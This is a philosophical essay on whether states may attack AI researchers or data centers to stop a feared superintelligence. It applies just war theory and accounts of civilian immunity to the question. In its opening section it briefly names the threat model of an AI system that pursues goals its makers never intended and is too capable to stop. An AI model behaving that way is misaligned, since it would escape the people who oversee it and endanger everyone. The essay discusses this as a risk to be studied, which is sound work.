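# Whether AI researchers and civilian data centers are legitimate targets of preventive coercion

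## The question and the rules it turns on

Preventive coercion is the use of threats or force to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. States have long used it against rivals' armies and weapons programs, and some strategists now propose using it against artificial intelligence. If a state believes that a foreign AI project threatens it, or threatens everyone, may it attack the project's researchers or the data centers that house its computers? Most of the researchers are civilian employees of private companies, and many of the data centers also handle work for banks, shops and hospitals, so the answer depends on the moral and legal rules that protect civilians in war.

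*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the two fears behind the proposal. One is that a rival will be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and will use it to dominate everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. At the extreme, a government might fear for its country's survival. The other fear is that nobody will be able to control the system, because it pursues goals its makers never intended and is too capable for them to stop. The project would then endanger its builders as much as the foreign state considering an attack on it.

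Neither danger is certain. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they add that a government may act on the fear of one anyway. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would start a war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again rather than let a rival pull decisively ahead. States have already killed scientists in rivals' nuclear programs, and *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall 2026) reports attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

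### How companies make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies build these systems, employing thousands of specialists to design, train and test them. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of the leading developers, all American, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind.

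A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a request. Training is the search for weights that produce good responses. Thousands of specialized chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the weights a little at a time. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and using them to answer requests. Engineers can copy the weights, so a company can train a model in one place and run it in many others.

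The chips sit in data centers, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as warehouses that use as much power as small cities. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its computing that year about evenly between inference for around a billion users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs of new models.

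Location also matters much less for training than for inference, which benefits from being close to its users because distance slows the answers, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). But the same chips can usually do both jobs, and a company can move work between sites, so data centers don't divide neatly into remote ones for training and local ones for inference.

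Ownership also makes it hard to separate frontier AI work from other computing. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which also sell computing to other customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and the other half supports both Google DeepMind and internal products such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's computing roughly evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. These figures describe whole companies, not single buildings. Some sites do serve one developer. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. But a developer may still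 use part of such a site to answer requests from its customers, which may include hospitals or banks.

Armed forces also rely on commercial clouds, so the same data centers carry military and civilian work, as *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out. Patell and Guest note that the US government has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign government may therefore regard an AI company as an arm of the enemy state even where the actual links are thin. That belief helps explain why a government might attack, but it does not make the company's employees soldiers.

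### From sanctions to killing

The mildest forms of preventive coercion include refusing to sell chips to a rival state, imposing sanctions on its AI companies and threatening worse. Covert sabotage goes further. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Open attacks on data centers or their power supplies are more severe still, and the most severe form is deliberately killing the people who develop the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws on much of this range in proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral dominance through AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow limited military action if diplomacy fails.

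The coercive steps differ in more than severity. Sanctions can ruin a company without injuring anyone, and the rules about targets in war mostly don't apply to them because those rules govern acts of violence. Bombing a data center destroys property and may kill the technicians inside, which the attacker foresees but need not intend. Someone who assassinates a researcher intends to kill that person. Much of the moral and legal argument depends on this difference between intended harm and harm that is only foreseen.

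Timing also matters, because preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen and preventive force against a more distant danger. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A preempting state wants to strike first rather than second, whereas a preventing state wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive. According to RAND, international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense and usually rejects preventive ones.

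An attack on a company that is still training a model would ordinarily count as preventive. The model may or may not give a rival government dangerous abilities in a year or two, and no attack from that government is imminent.

### Whether to fight and how to fight

Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, separates the question of whether to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how to fight (*jus in bello*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. It lists three for conduct within war: discrimination, proportionality and necessity.

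**Discrimination**, which lawyers call distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A pilot may bomb an enemy airfield but not the apartment block across the road. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies this test to civilian infrastructure.

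**Noncombatant immunity** is the part of the principle of discrimination that protects people. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A general who shells a town to frighten its government into surrender violates it, even if the shelling ends the war sooner. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

**Proportionality** limits the civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Such harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage the attacker seeks. An army may destroy a large ammunition depot even if the blast will probably injure someone on a nearby farm, but it may not destroy one parked truck if it knows the explosion will bring down a crowded apartment building.

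**Necessity** rules out harm that the person using force could avoid while still achieving the same legitimate end. In the encyclopedia's self-defense example, killing someone who threatens your life is proportionate, but it is unnecessary and therefore wrong if you could stop them by knocking them out.

People often confuse proportionality with necessity, but the two require different comparisons. Judging proportionality means comparing an action with doing nothing about the threat, while judging necessity means comparing it with the other ways of dealing with the threat. Both judgments come before anyone knows the outcome, so they have to rely on probabilities.

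Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign project has a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths. A strike with a 50 percent chance of stopping the project would avert 50 expected deaths. If it also killed 30 bystanders, the net saving would be 20 expected deaths, so by a simple count of lives the strike would be better than doing nothing. But if negotiation had a 40 percent chance of success and killed no one, it would avert 40 expected deaths, and by the same count the strike would be unnecessary. If the strike's chance of success were actually 20 percent, it would avert 20 expected deaths and kill 30 people, so it would also be disproportionate.

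Few philosophers would stop at such a count. Most give more weight to harm an attacker intends than to harm the attacker only foresees, and many ask whether the victims bear responsibility for the threat. The legal test is narrower because it weighs civilian harm against the military advantage of a particular attack, not against every life the war might save. The count itself may also be wrong. A tenfold error in the first probability would reverse the result, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong.

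### Why a just cause does not settle the targets

A government may have an excellent reason to fight and still choose a forbidden target. A country that repels an invasion has a just cause, but it may not bomb the invader's schools. Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that just war theory can condemn a war with the best overall outcome if the war lacks the right kind of cause, and that the theory separately restricts whom the fighters may target.

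The law of armed conflict has the same structure. Its main modern text on targeting is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which entered into force in 1978. In the preamble, the member states reaffirm that its protections apply to everyone they cover, whatever cause each side claims to be fighting for, and declare that nothing in the Protocol authorizes aggression. Choosing targets carefully therefore does not excuse a state for starting an unlawful war, and the state it attacks still may not attack civilians. The Protocol applies from the beginning of an armed conflict, so it covers a preventive strike that starts a war between two states.

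In *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the basic rules as distinction, proportionality and precautions. It holds that they are also customary law, which binds states such as the United States that never ratified the Protocol. The legal rule closest to necessity is precautions, under which an attacker must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as giving a warning where circumstances allow.

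If a government is right that a foreign AI project would endanger millions of people, it has a grave cause. It still has to show that a given data center is a military objective, that the harm to the center's other users is not excessive, and that no milder measure would work. To justify killing a researcher, it has to show that she has lost her immunity, and the size of the danger is not evidence of that. Some philosophers would allow a rare exception to immunity in what Michael Walzer called a supreme emergency, a danger so grave and close that it may override the protection of civilians.

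### Law and morality

The "may" in the opening question can mean "may legally" or "may morally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as distinct and equally important questions, and philosophers disagree about how closely the answers should match. Traditionalists, the most influential being Walzer, largely follow the law. They hold that soldiers on both sides may fight one another whatever the merits of their cause, and that civilians on both sides are immune from attack. Revisionists judge people in war more as they would outside it, by what each person has done. Their central idea is liability to attack. A person is liable if her own conduct means that attacking her would not wrong her.

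On the revisionist view, the law can permit attacks on people who are not morally liable to attack and forbid attacks on people who are. A conscript who defends his village against an unjust invasion has done nothing to forfeit his life, yet the law of armed conflict lets the invaders kill him. The law also forbids the defenders to target a civilian official who invents the pretext for the invasion but never touches a weapon, although she bears more responsibility for the killing than most of the soldiers do. Whether that responsibility makes her morally liable is contested, and Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, reports significant disagreement about how far civilians are liable to attack at all.

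The same gap could arise for an AI researcher. One might argue that someone who knowingly builds a system that threatens millions is morally liable, even though the law still protects her as a civilian. Most revisionists think, largely for practical reasons, that the law should stay much as it is, though they also tend to think that a person whose conscience conflicts with the law should follow her conscience. So even a sound argument that a particular researcher is morally liable would not show that states should have a legal right to kill researchers.

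## Why civilians may not be attacked, and how they lose that protection

Killing people is wrong in ordinary life, and war does not obviously change that for people who take no part in it. Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that everyone starts out with a right not to be attacked, and that we need to explain how some people lose it. He was replying to the French historian Marc Bloch, who he thought had the problem backwards. After France's defeat in 1940, Bloch wrote that all adults in a nation in peril have the same duties, and that he could not see why age, poor health or a civilian profession should give anyone a right to escape the common danger.

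Philosophers disagree about why civilians may not be attacked, and their disagreement matters most for people who contribute to a war without fighting in it. Suppose a country is waging an unjust war, and the people on its side include a tank driver, a civilian who fills shells in a factory, a civilian baker whose bread all goes to the army, and a university physicist who published equations years ago that weapons designers later used in a bomb. Which of them may the other side deliberately kill?

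### Taking part in the fighting

On the functional account, whether people may be attacked depends on what they are doing. Elizabeth Anscombe's *War and Murder* (1961) gives one of the earlier modern versions. It defines murder as killing innocent people on purpose, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. No court has tried the enemy's soldiers, so she needs a sense of "innocent" that doesn't depend on a verdict. She says people stop being innocent when they engage in an "objectively unjust proceeding" that the attacker has a right to make his concern, most commonly an unjust attack on him. He may then attack them to stop them, along with their supply lines and armament factories. She considers it murder to target people who grow crops or make clothes, even if they also stand in the way of his victory.

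Anscombe blamed pacifists for obscuring this distinction. She argued that people who come to believe all killing is wicked, but see no way to avoid it, end up setting no limits on whom they kill.

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, tries to explain why the distinction should matter so much. He begins with the idea that hostility is a relation between people and has to suit its target. Something about the person attacked must make the attack appropriate, and a good result is not enough. In an argument with a taxi driver over the fare, mocking his accent or flattening one of his tires is fighting dirty, because neither has anything to do with the fare. If a man is throwing grenades at your position, you may fire a machine gun at him, but you may not fire at his wife and children to distract him, even if this would let you capture him, because the danger does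 not come from them.

Nagel argues that an army is dangerous because its members are armed and are using their arms. People who contribute to its arms and logistics contribute to that danger. People who feed the soldiers instead keep them alive as human beings, even though a starving soldier cannot fight. Nagel therefore rules out attacks on farmers and food suppliers, though he does not claim that the line between the two groups is sharp.

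Civilians' protection from attack has almost nothing to do with guilt. Nagel uses "innocent" to mean currently harmless. On his view, you may kill a conscript who feels only love as he drives a tank toward you, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports her government's evil policies. Whether people deserve to die, if anyone does, therefore doesn't settle whether soldiers are justified in killing them in war.

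Walzer makes nearly the same distinction, between workers who make what soldiers need to fight and workers who make what soldiers need to live, "like all the rest of us." An enemy may attack people in a tank factory when militarily necessary, but not people in a food-processing plant, even one that produces only army rations. Everyone needs food, clothing and medicine in peacetime too, so people who supply them to soldiers are doing nothing especially warlike.

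Walzer still distinguishes the tank-factory workers from soldiers, who are legitimate targets at any time. He retells several stories of men who had an enemy in their sights and didn't want to shoot. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man. George Orwell did not shoot at a soldier who ran past holding up his trousers. Walzer calls such refusals acts of kindness, by soldiers who were permitted to shoot. An army trains its soldiers, arms them and makes them fight on command, which sets them apart from civilians as a class even when they are not fighting.

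Munitions workers carry no arms and are not ready to fight, so Walzer allows an enemy to attack them only in the factory, while they are doing the work that threatens him, and not in their homes. Even at the factory, he must not attack them if he can stop the work, or seize or destroy what they make, in some other way without significant risk. Walzer uses merchant sailors as an example. The old rules of naval war protected crews who carried military supplies, because a warship could usually stop and seize their vessel without shooting at them. Submarines could not do this because they were vulnerable on the surface and had no room for prisoners. Walzer argues that the sailors therefore lost their protection. The safety of people who supply an army thus depends partly on what weapons the other side has.

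The functional account gives fairly clear answers for the four people. An enemy may kill the tank driver anywhere, but may kill the shell worker only at work and only if no milder measure would be enough. He may not target the baker. He also may not target the physicist if she has gone on teaching and has nothing to do with weapons, since she is harmless now. If she had joined the bomb project, she would be much closer to the shell worker, because Walzer's category includes people whose work contributes directly to the business of war, as well as those who physically make the weapons.

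The answers become less clear if the baker is in the army. Nagel's principle looks at a person's job, so it would seem to protect an army cook. For Walzer, the cook may be attacked because he is a soldier, whatever his job. Koontz finds Walzer inconsistent in how he decides the immunity of soldiers and of civilians. Koontz argues that a civilian can lose immunity only by posing a direct threat, a stricter test that would protect more people.

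Even if the baker may not be deliberately attacked, a bomb aimed at the shell factory could kill him if he lives beside it. The traditional doctrine of double effect permits this if the attacker intends only to hit the factory and the harm is proportionate. Walzer thinks this is too permissive. He argues that attackers must also try to reduce the harm, and accept some danger to themselves in doing so. He cites Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted into cellars before throwing bombs into them, even though any Germans inside might have come out firing. In one cellar, Richards found a French family who had been too frightened to answer his first shouts.

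### Being responsible for the threat

Jeff McMahan, the most influential of the revisionists, thinks the functional account rests on a mistake about self-defense. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) points out that an army in its barracks, equipped only for defense and planning no war, threatens nobody. By the functional test its members should still be immune, yet under the traditional theory, an aggressor who kills them in a surprise attack does them no wrong. The fact that these soldiers would fight if attacked does not set them apart, since many civilians would too. Army doctors are also a problem for the test, because they contribute quite directly to the war by healing wounded soldiers and sending them back into combat.

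McMahan's deeper objection starts from Walzer's own example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for his gun. The robber can't plead self-defense, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan asks why an invading soldier should be in a better position when he shoots someone defending her country. Walzer answers that states conscript soldiers, deceive them and appeal to their sense of duty, so the war is not their crime. McMahan accepts that many soldiers have such excuses, but an excuse shows only that we should not blame or punish a person for what he did, not that he was permitted to do it.

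If McMahan is right, posing a threat does not by itself make a person lose her immunity, since the guard and the defender both pose threats and neither has done anything to forfeit her life. He argues from an imaginary case that a person can also lose immunity without posing a threat. A villain kidnaps a woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down. Later an accident leaves the villain bedridden, on a respirator, and unable to call her off. You can shoot her, or you can escape in the villain's car by taking the battery that powers his respirator, which will kill him. Only the woman now poses a threat, but most people would say that if one of them has to die, it should be the villain, because he is responsible for the fact that anyone has to die.

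McMahan concludes that a person becomes liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that gives its victims a just cause for war. The tank driver is liable because his country's war is unjust. If the war were just, he would be no more liable than the baker. Anscombe had already tied the loss of innocence to an unjust proceeding, but she did not extend it to people who are responsible for a threat without taking part in it.

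McMahan thinks civilians can lose their protection from attack, and gives the example of executives of the United Fruit Company. In 1954 they persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organize a coup in Guatemala, where the elected government had nationalized some of the company's unused land. McMahan judges the executives at least as responsible for the resulting deaths as the soldiers who carried out the coup. He argues that attacking the executives would have been permissible if it would have prevented the coup as effectively as attacking the soldiers, and perhaps preferable if fewer people would have died.

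McMahan uses "responsible" in a sense that includes people who are not to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own is responsible, in this sense, for the danger it creates. Liability theorists dispute whether blameless people can be liable to attack.

### Too many civilians or too few soldiers

Many people bear some responsibility for a country's wars because they vote for them, pay taxes, write newspaper columns supporting them or make the equipment. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman 2020) sets out the problem this creates, which Seth Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. If a small degree of responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, most soldiers on the unjust side are liable, but so are most civilians. A stricter standard exempts the civilians but also most of those soldiers, so even a country with a just cause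 can hardly fight without killing people who have kept their right to life.

We tend to underestimate the second half of the dilemma because we picture soldiers firing. Walzer cites a study by S. L. A. Marshall which found that the great majority of American front-line troops in the Second World War never fired their guns. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, but any large army contains frightened conscripts, clerks and mechanics who do less for the war than a skilled worker in an arms factory.

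According to Beebee and Kaiserman, Helen Frowe argues in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that many civilians on the unjust side have forfeited their right not to be killed. They are still protected because an attacker usually can't identify them, or can't reach them without also killing innocent people. This would give little protection to someone the enemy can identify and attack without harming others.

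McMahan tries to limit how many civilians are liable to attack by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. On the traditional view, an attacker decides whether force against a legitimate target is proportionate by comparing the gravity of the threat with the harm he would inflict. McMahan adds the target's degree of responsibility. In the 1991 Gulf War, he argues, the coalition could inflict as much harm on Iraq's elite, volunteer Republican Guard as was necessary to stop it, but perhaps ought to have taken extra risks to spare conscripts whom the regime had forced into the desert with threats. Voters and taxpayers are much less responsible than either group. They might be liable to some of the effects of sanctions, but bombing them would be wholly disproportionate. It would also achieve little, since each of them contributes so little to the war. Because soldiers can rarely tell which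 civilians are responsible, McMahan wants them to presume that all civilians are innocent.

Most of these replies depend on facts that may not hold in every case. For example, an intelligence service may know a good deal about a particular civilian, and that civilian may contribute more than a company of infantry.

In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Cécile Fabre (2009) rejects the distinction that Nagel and Walzer rely on. She sees no general reason why people who supply weapons should contribute more to an unjust threat than people who supply food or medical care. In her view, whether someone loses protection depends on whether their own contribution is causally significant enough. Fabre places a worker who tightens screws on tank engines below that threshold, along with one who adjusts the speed of a food-packaging machine and someone who designs a tiny component of a gun.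 Someone who takes charge of negotiating a factory's contracts with the army might be above it, as might a driver who delivers munitions or protective clothing to an armored division. Her view would usually protect both the shell worker and the baker, whereas Walzer would protect only the baker.

Fabre appeals to intuition about which contributions are large. Beebee and Kaiserman propose a more exact measure for cases where several causes jointly bring about an effect. Each cause's contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. In their example, a very drunk driver crashes in a mild rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent, and the rain about 18 percent.

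Applied to war, the measure undermines Fabre's examples. The worker who tightened the screw contributed almost nothing if dozens of people could have done it and inspectors would have caught a loose one. She may have contributed a great deal if she was the only specialist who could do the job and noticed the fault by luck just before the tank left for the front. A munitions driver whom any colleague could have replaced may have contributed very little.

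The same goes for the physicist. Suppose the chance of a bomb is 0.1 given her publication and 0.9 given the weapons program, because the program's staff would probably have worked out the equations themselves. Her share is then 10 percent. If the staff could not have managed without her, so that the second figure was also 0.1, her share rises to 50 percent, even though she did the same thing in both cases. Her liability to be killed would depend partly on how capable the program's staff were, and an attacker would have to guess at that too.

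Other philosophers doubt that a person's liability to harm depends on how much they contribute to a threat. Carolina Sartorio argues in a post on the blog Justice Everywhere (2020) that causation does not come in degrees. One can measure a cause by how necessary it was or by how close it came to being sufficient, and the two measures sometimes rank the same causes differently. Victor Tadros accepts that causing a threat matters but denies that causing more of it makes a person liable to more harm.

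Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, goes further and denies that a person must have caused a threat to be liable to defensive harm. Beebee and Kaiserman defend the more common view with the case of a man who carelessly drops a cigarette and starts a forest fire. Firefighters put it out, but lightning then starts another fire that endangers someone's life. Although the man was careless, nobody may use him as a human shield against the second fire, because he did not start it. If Christie is right, the fact that most civilians contribute little to a threat protects them less than Fabre and McMahan hope.

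### Keeping the rule whatever people deserve

In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), George Mavrodes doubted that any difference in guilt or innocence could justify the line between soldiers and civilians. He asked readers to imagine that nations settled their disputes by single combat between two champions, which would save an enormous number of lives if both sides accepted the result. He saw the ban on attacking civilians as a more modest arrangement of the same kind, which confines the killing to a limited group. On this view, the duty to spare civilians resembles the duty to drive on the agreed side of the road. People have it because others follow the rule, and they might no longer have it if the rule broke down.

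That last implication troubles many readers, since it seems to make civilians' protection depend on how their own army behaves. Jeremy Waldron replies in *Civilians, Terrorism, and Deadly Serious Conventions* (2010) that a rule can be a convention and still be binding. Killing people is murder unless something permits it. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill combatants but not civilians, so a soldier who deliberately kills a civilian commits murder as well as breaking a useful custom.

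McMahan is among the revisionists who would keep the law's protection of civilians. Most soldiers on both sides of any war believe their cause is just, so if the law allowed them to kill civilians who were responsible for an unjust war, both sides would do so. He also agrees with Mavrodes that when one side abandons such a rule, the other may no longer have to keep it. Walzer objects that soldiers won't obey a limit just because it is useful, and that it has to match their sense of what is right. McMahan replies that poison gas isn't obviously worse than artillery if used only on the battlefield, yet armies mostly obey the ban on it because everyone can see that breaking it would leave everyone worse off.

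A convention of this kind works with broad categories, so singling out individuals is awkward. Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, a study of Israel's killing of militants, notes that the Union Army's code in the American Civil War forbade either side to declare a particular enemy an outlaw whom anyone might kill. Ordinary soldiers may kill one another without being guilty of anything, but putting a name on a list implies that the person is guilty. Once one government does this, others can do the same. Gross thinks named killing might be defensible against fighters who wear no uniform, if there is no other way to disable them, but he would still treat it with considerable caution.

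Lazar defends sparing civilians on moral grounds that don't depend on convention or on civilians' liability to attack. His *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017) grants that McMahan and his allies have radically undermined Walzer's defense of immunity. *Sparing Civilians* (2015) argues that killing civilians is nearly always worse than killing soldiers, even when neither has done anything to become liable. An attacker who kills civilians to frighten their government uses their deaths as a means to that end, whereas one who kills a soldier is usually just removing an obstacle. Attacks on civilians are also less often necessary for winning and more likely to kill someone innocent, and civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves.

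These reasons make immunity a matter of degree. They show that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, but it can still be justified if enough depends on it. They also apply more strongly to some civilians than to others. Killing the shell worker stops some shells from reaching the front, so the attacker is removing an obstacle much as he would by killing a soldier, but she is still defenseless and may be innocent.

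### Four people, four accounts

The table assumes that all four people are on the unjust side and that the baker is a civilian. If their country were fighting justly, attacking any of them would be impermissible under the liability account, but the answers under the functional and convention accounts would not change.

| Person | Functional account | Liability account | Convention account | Lazar's comparison |
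|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank driver | A target at any time, even off duty | Liable, though a conscript's excuses call for restraint | A target, as a combatant | May be innocent, but killing him is less bad than killing a civilian |
| Shell-factory worker | A target only at work, and only if no milder measure will do | Liable if responsible enough; Fabre's threshold usually spares her | Immune as a civilian, though the factory may be a target | Worse to kill than the driver, but by a smaller margin than the baker |
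| Army's baker | Immune | Treated like the shell worker if his contribution is as large; usually spared | Immune | Much worse to kill than the driver |
| Physicist | Immune unless she now works on weapons | Depends on what she could foresee, how much she contributed and whether killing her would stop the bomb | Immune | Much worse to kill than the driver, unless she now works on weapons |

The convention column follows the current rule among states, under which civilians lose their immunity only by taking a direct part in hostilities. States could agree on a different rule, and people who think of immunity as a convention would then have to respect it.

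Of the four cases, the physicist's depends most on details. Under the liability account, being harmless today does not protect her, just as it did not protect the villain. If she published a general result that nobody expected to have military uses, she bears little or no responsibility for the bomb. If she knew what her government wanted the equations for, she may bear a good deal. But McMahan holds that people are liable only to force that is necessary to remove the threat. Taking the villain's battery meets that condition because it lets you escape. Killing the physicist after she has published would be hard to justify however responsible she is, because it would not stop people who have read the equations from using them. The case for attacking her is stronger if the bomb still needs work that only she can do, a situation the philosopher Tamar Meisels has examined in writing about nuclear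 scientists.

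## Force used before any attack has begun

Philosophers developed their accounts of civilian immunity mainly for wars already under way. A preventive attack kills people who have attacked nobody, to avert a harm that depends on decisions others have not yet made.

The traditional theory already had trouble justifying an attack on soldiers sitting peacefully in their barracks, and in a preventive war that problem extends to all the enemy's soldiers. McMahan points out in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* that if these soldiers were already threatening anyone, a war against them would not be preventive. On the traditional theory, then, a preventive war has no legitimate targets, not even soldiers. Walzer similarly objects that states that fight over a merely prospective danger kill soldiers who were doing nothing wrong. McMahan gives the example of an American soldier who walks onto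 a Swedish army base today and kills a soldier there, which is plainly murder even though the victim wears a uniform and may carry a gun. If a soldier's uniform isn't enough to make him a legitimate target in peacetime, a civilian's job at a weapons laboratory can hardly be enough by itself.

### What a person must have done

McMahan discusses the problem at length in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. He imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes. More than 99 percent of the people who carry it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Many of us would reluctantly agree to lock the boy up for life. McMahan thinks this might be permissible, but only in the way that quarantine is. The boy has done nothing to lose his rights, so the prediction doesn't make him liable to be confined. It may be a reason to override his rights, but we would still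 be wronging him, and we would owe him as normal and happy a life as we could arrange.

To be liable, a person must have done something, and McMahan describes three ways this can happen before any attack. One is an earlier offense. In one example, a husband with a history of violent jealousy is holding his wife captive. The army will send him abroad in two days, but she reasonably believes he may kill her before then. The captivity makes him liable to defensive force. Killing him only to avoid two days of captivity would be disproportionate, but the captivity and the threat to her life together justify killing him in his sleep. The offense has to contribute to the danger, so cheating on his taxes would not count. McMahan thinks Iraq might have been liable in a similar way in 2003 if it had kept weapons of mass destruction in breach of its 1991 ceasefire, which it had not.

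A person can also become liable by planning an attack. Suppose an illness is about to paralyze you temporarily, and an enemy plans to kill you while you are helpless. You have read his plan in his diary, but the police don't believe you and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, because he has already taken the first steps of a murder. He sees a rough parallel in Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, since an official Baghdad newspaper had written that Iraq intended the reactor for use against "the Zionist enemy." But Israel attacked a building and timed the raid to minimize casualties, so the parallel gives little support to killing scientists.

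McMahan's most controversial ground for liability is intention alone. If you know that an enemy has decided to kill you, McMahan thinks the enemy is liable even if he has made no preparations, because his decision has greatly raised the risk to your life. The law and mainstream just war theory require an outward act. McMahan admits that we almost never know other people's intentions well enough to rely on his view, and that predicting what a government will do is harder still.

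Building the means of attack is not a separate ground for liability. Iraq's weapons would have counted against it because it had no right to keep them, and its reactor because of the reactor's apparent purpose. Someone who helps build a dangerous technology is not liable on any of these three grounds if her country is entitled to have it and nobody plans to misuse it. McMahan leaves open whether a weaker link to a future attack might be enough.

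### Joining an army

In another of McMahan's cases, a country's leaders are secretly planning a war of aggression for next year. Its soldiers are training at their bases and know nothing about the plan. The question is what could make these soldiers liable to attack now.

The best answer McMahan finds is that soldiers are liable to preventive attack because they chose to join, which committed them to fight when ordered, and their leaders are now preparing to give them an unjust order. Together these facts make the soldiers liable through bad luck rather than fault. It isn't enough that they will attack later, since in a long war against a country with universal conscription the same is true of teenagers in their last years of school. Nor is it enough that they would obey an unjust order, because Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most people would.

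Even this leaves out soldiers who joined at gunpoint, those who would refuse to fight in an unjust war, and those who will have left the army by next year. An attacker can't identify them, so a preventive war almost inevitably means deliberately killing some innocent people. The other soldiers bear so little responsibility that only a very grave threat could justify killing them.

A civilian engineer has never promised to fight on command, so this argument doesn't apply to her. But her position may be worse than the soldiers' in another way. If she knows what her weapon is for, she is already helping to prepare the planned war, while they have so far done nothing toward it. That makes her more like a member of a conspiracy, but there may be no conspiracy yet if her leaders haven't decided what they will do with the weapon. David Luban, a philosopher of law, notes in *Preventive War* (2004)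 that even the leaders of a threatening state may not know their own intentions a few years ahead.

### Rules for governments that can be wrong

Governments have to guess at facts that are given in the imaginary cases. Luban therefore asks what rule would work best if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a general permission to attack whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later. Such a permission would have let India and Pakistan attack each other, and let either superpower strike first in the Cold War if it saw a favorable moment. Officials are bad at estimating such dangers, and once they have attacked, nobody can find out whether they were right.

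A general permission would also create new dangers, as Shue (2005) explains in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*. If states rarely strike first, each can safely wait and knows that its rival can too. If striking first becomes acceptable, each state has reason to fear that its rival will attack out of fear of being attacked. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who are determined to kill, because restraint would not change their behavior.

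Both Walzer and Luban would still allow some attacks before the enemy strikes. Walzer requires a "sufficient threat," meaning a clear intent to injure, active preparations that make the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Luban would let a threatened state attack a rogue state that is arming, if the rogue state's ideology and record of violence make it very likely to attack. He would not let other countries attack on the threatened state's behalf.

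Luban defines imminence by probability rather than time, and he recognizes that a government could abuse this definition. Suppose a government estimates a 10 percent chance of attack each year and treats an 80 percent chance as imminent. The chance of at least one attack within *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80 percent after a little more than 15 years. A rival that probably has no intention of attacking would then count as an imminent threat. Luban therefore requires evidence about the rival's policies and intentions. He also excludes threats to a country's prosperity as grounds for force, because otherwise Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor by its dependence on imported raw materials.

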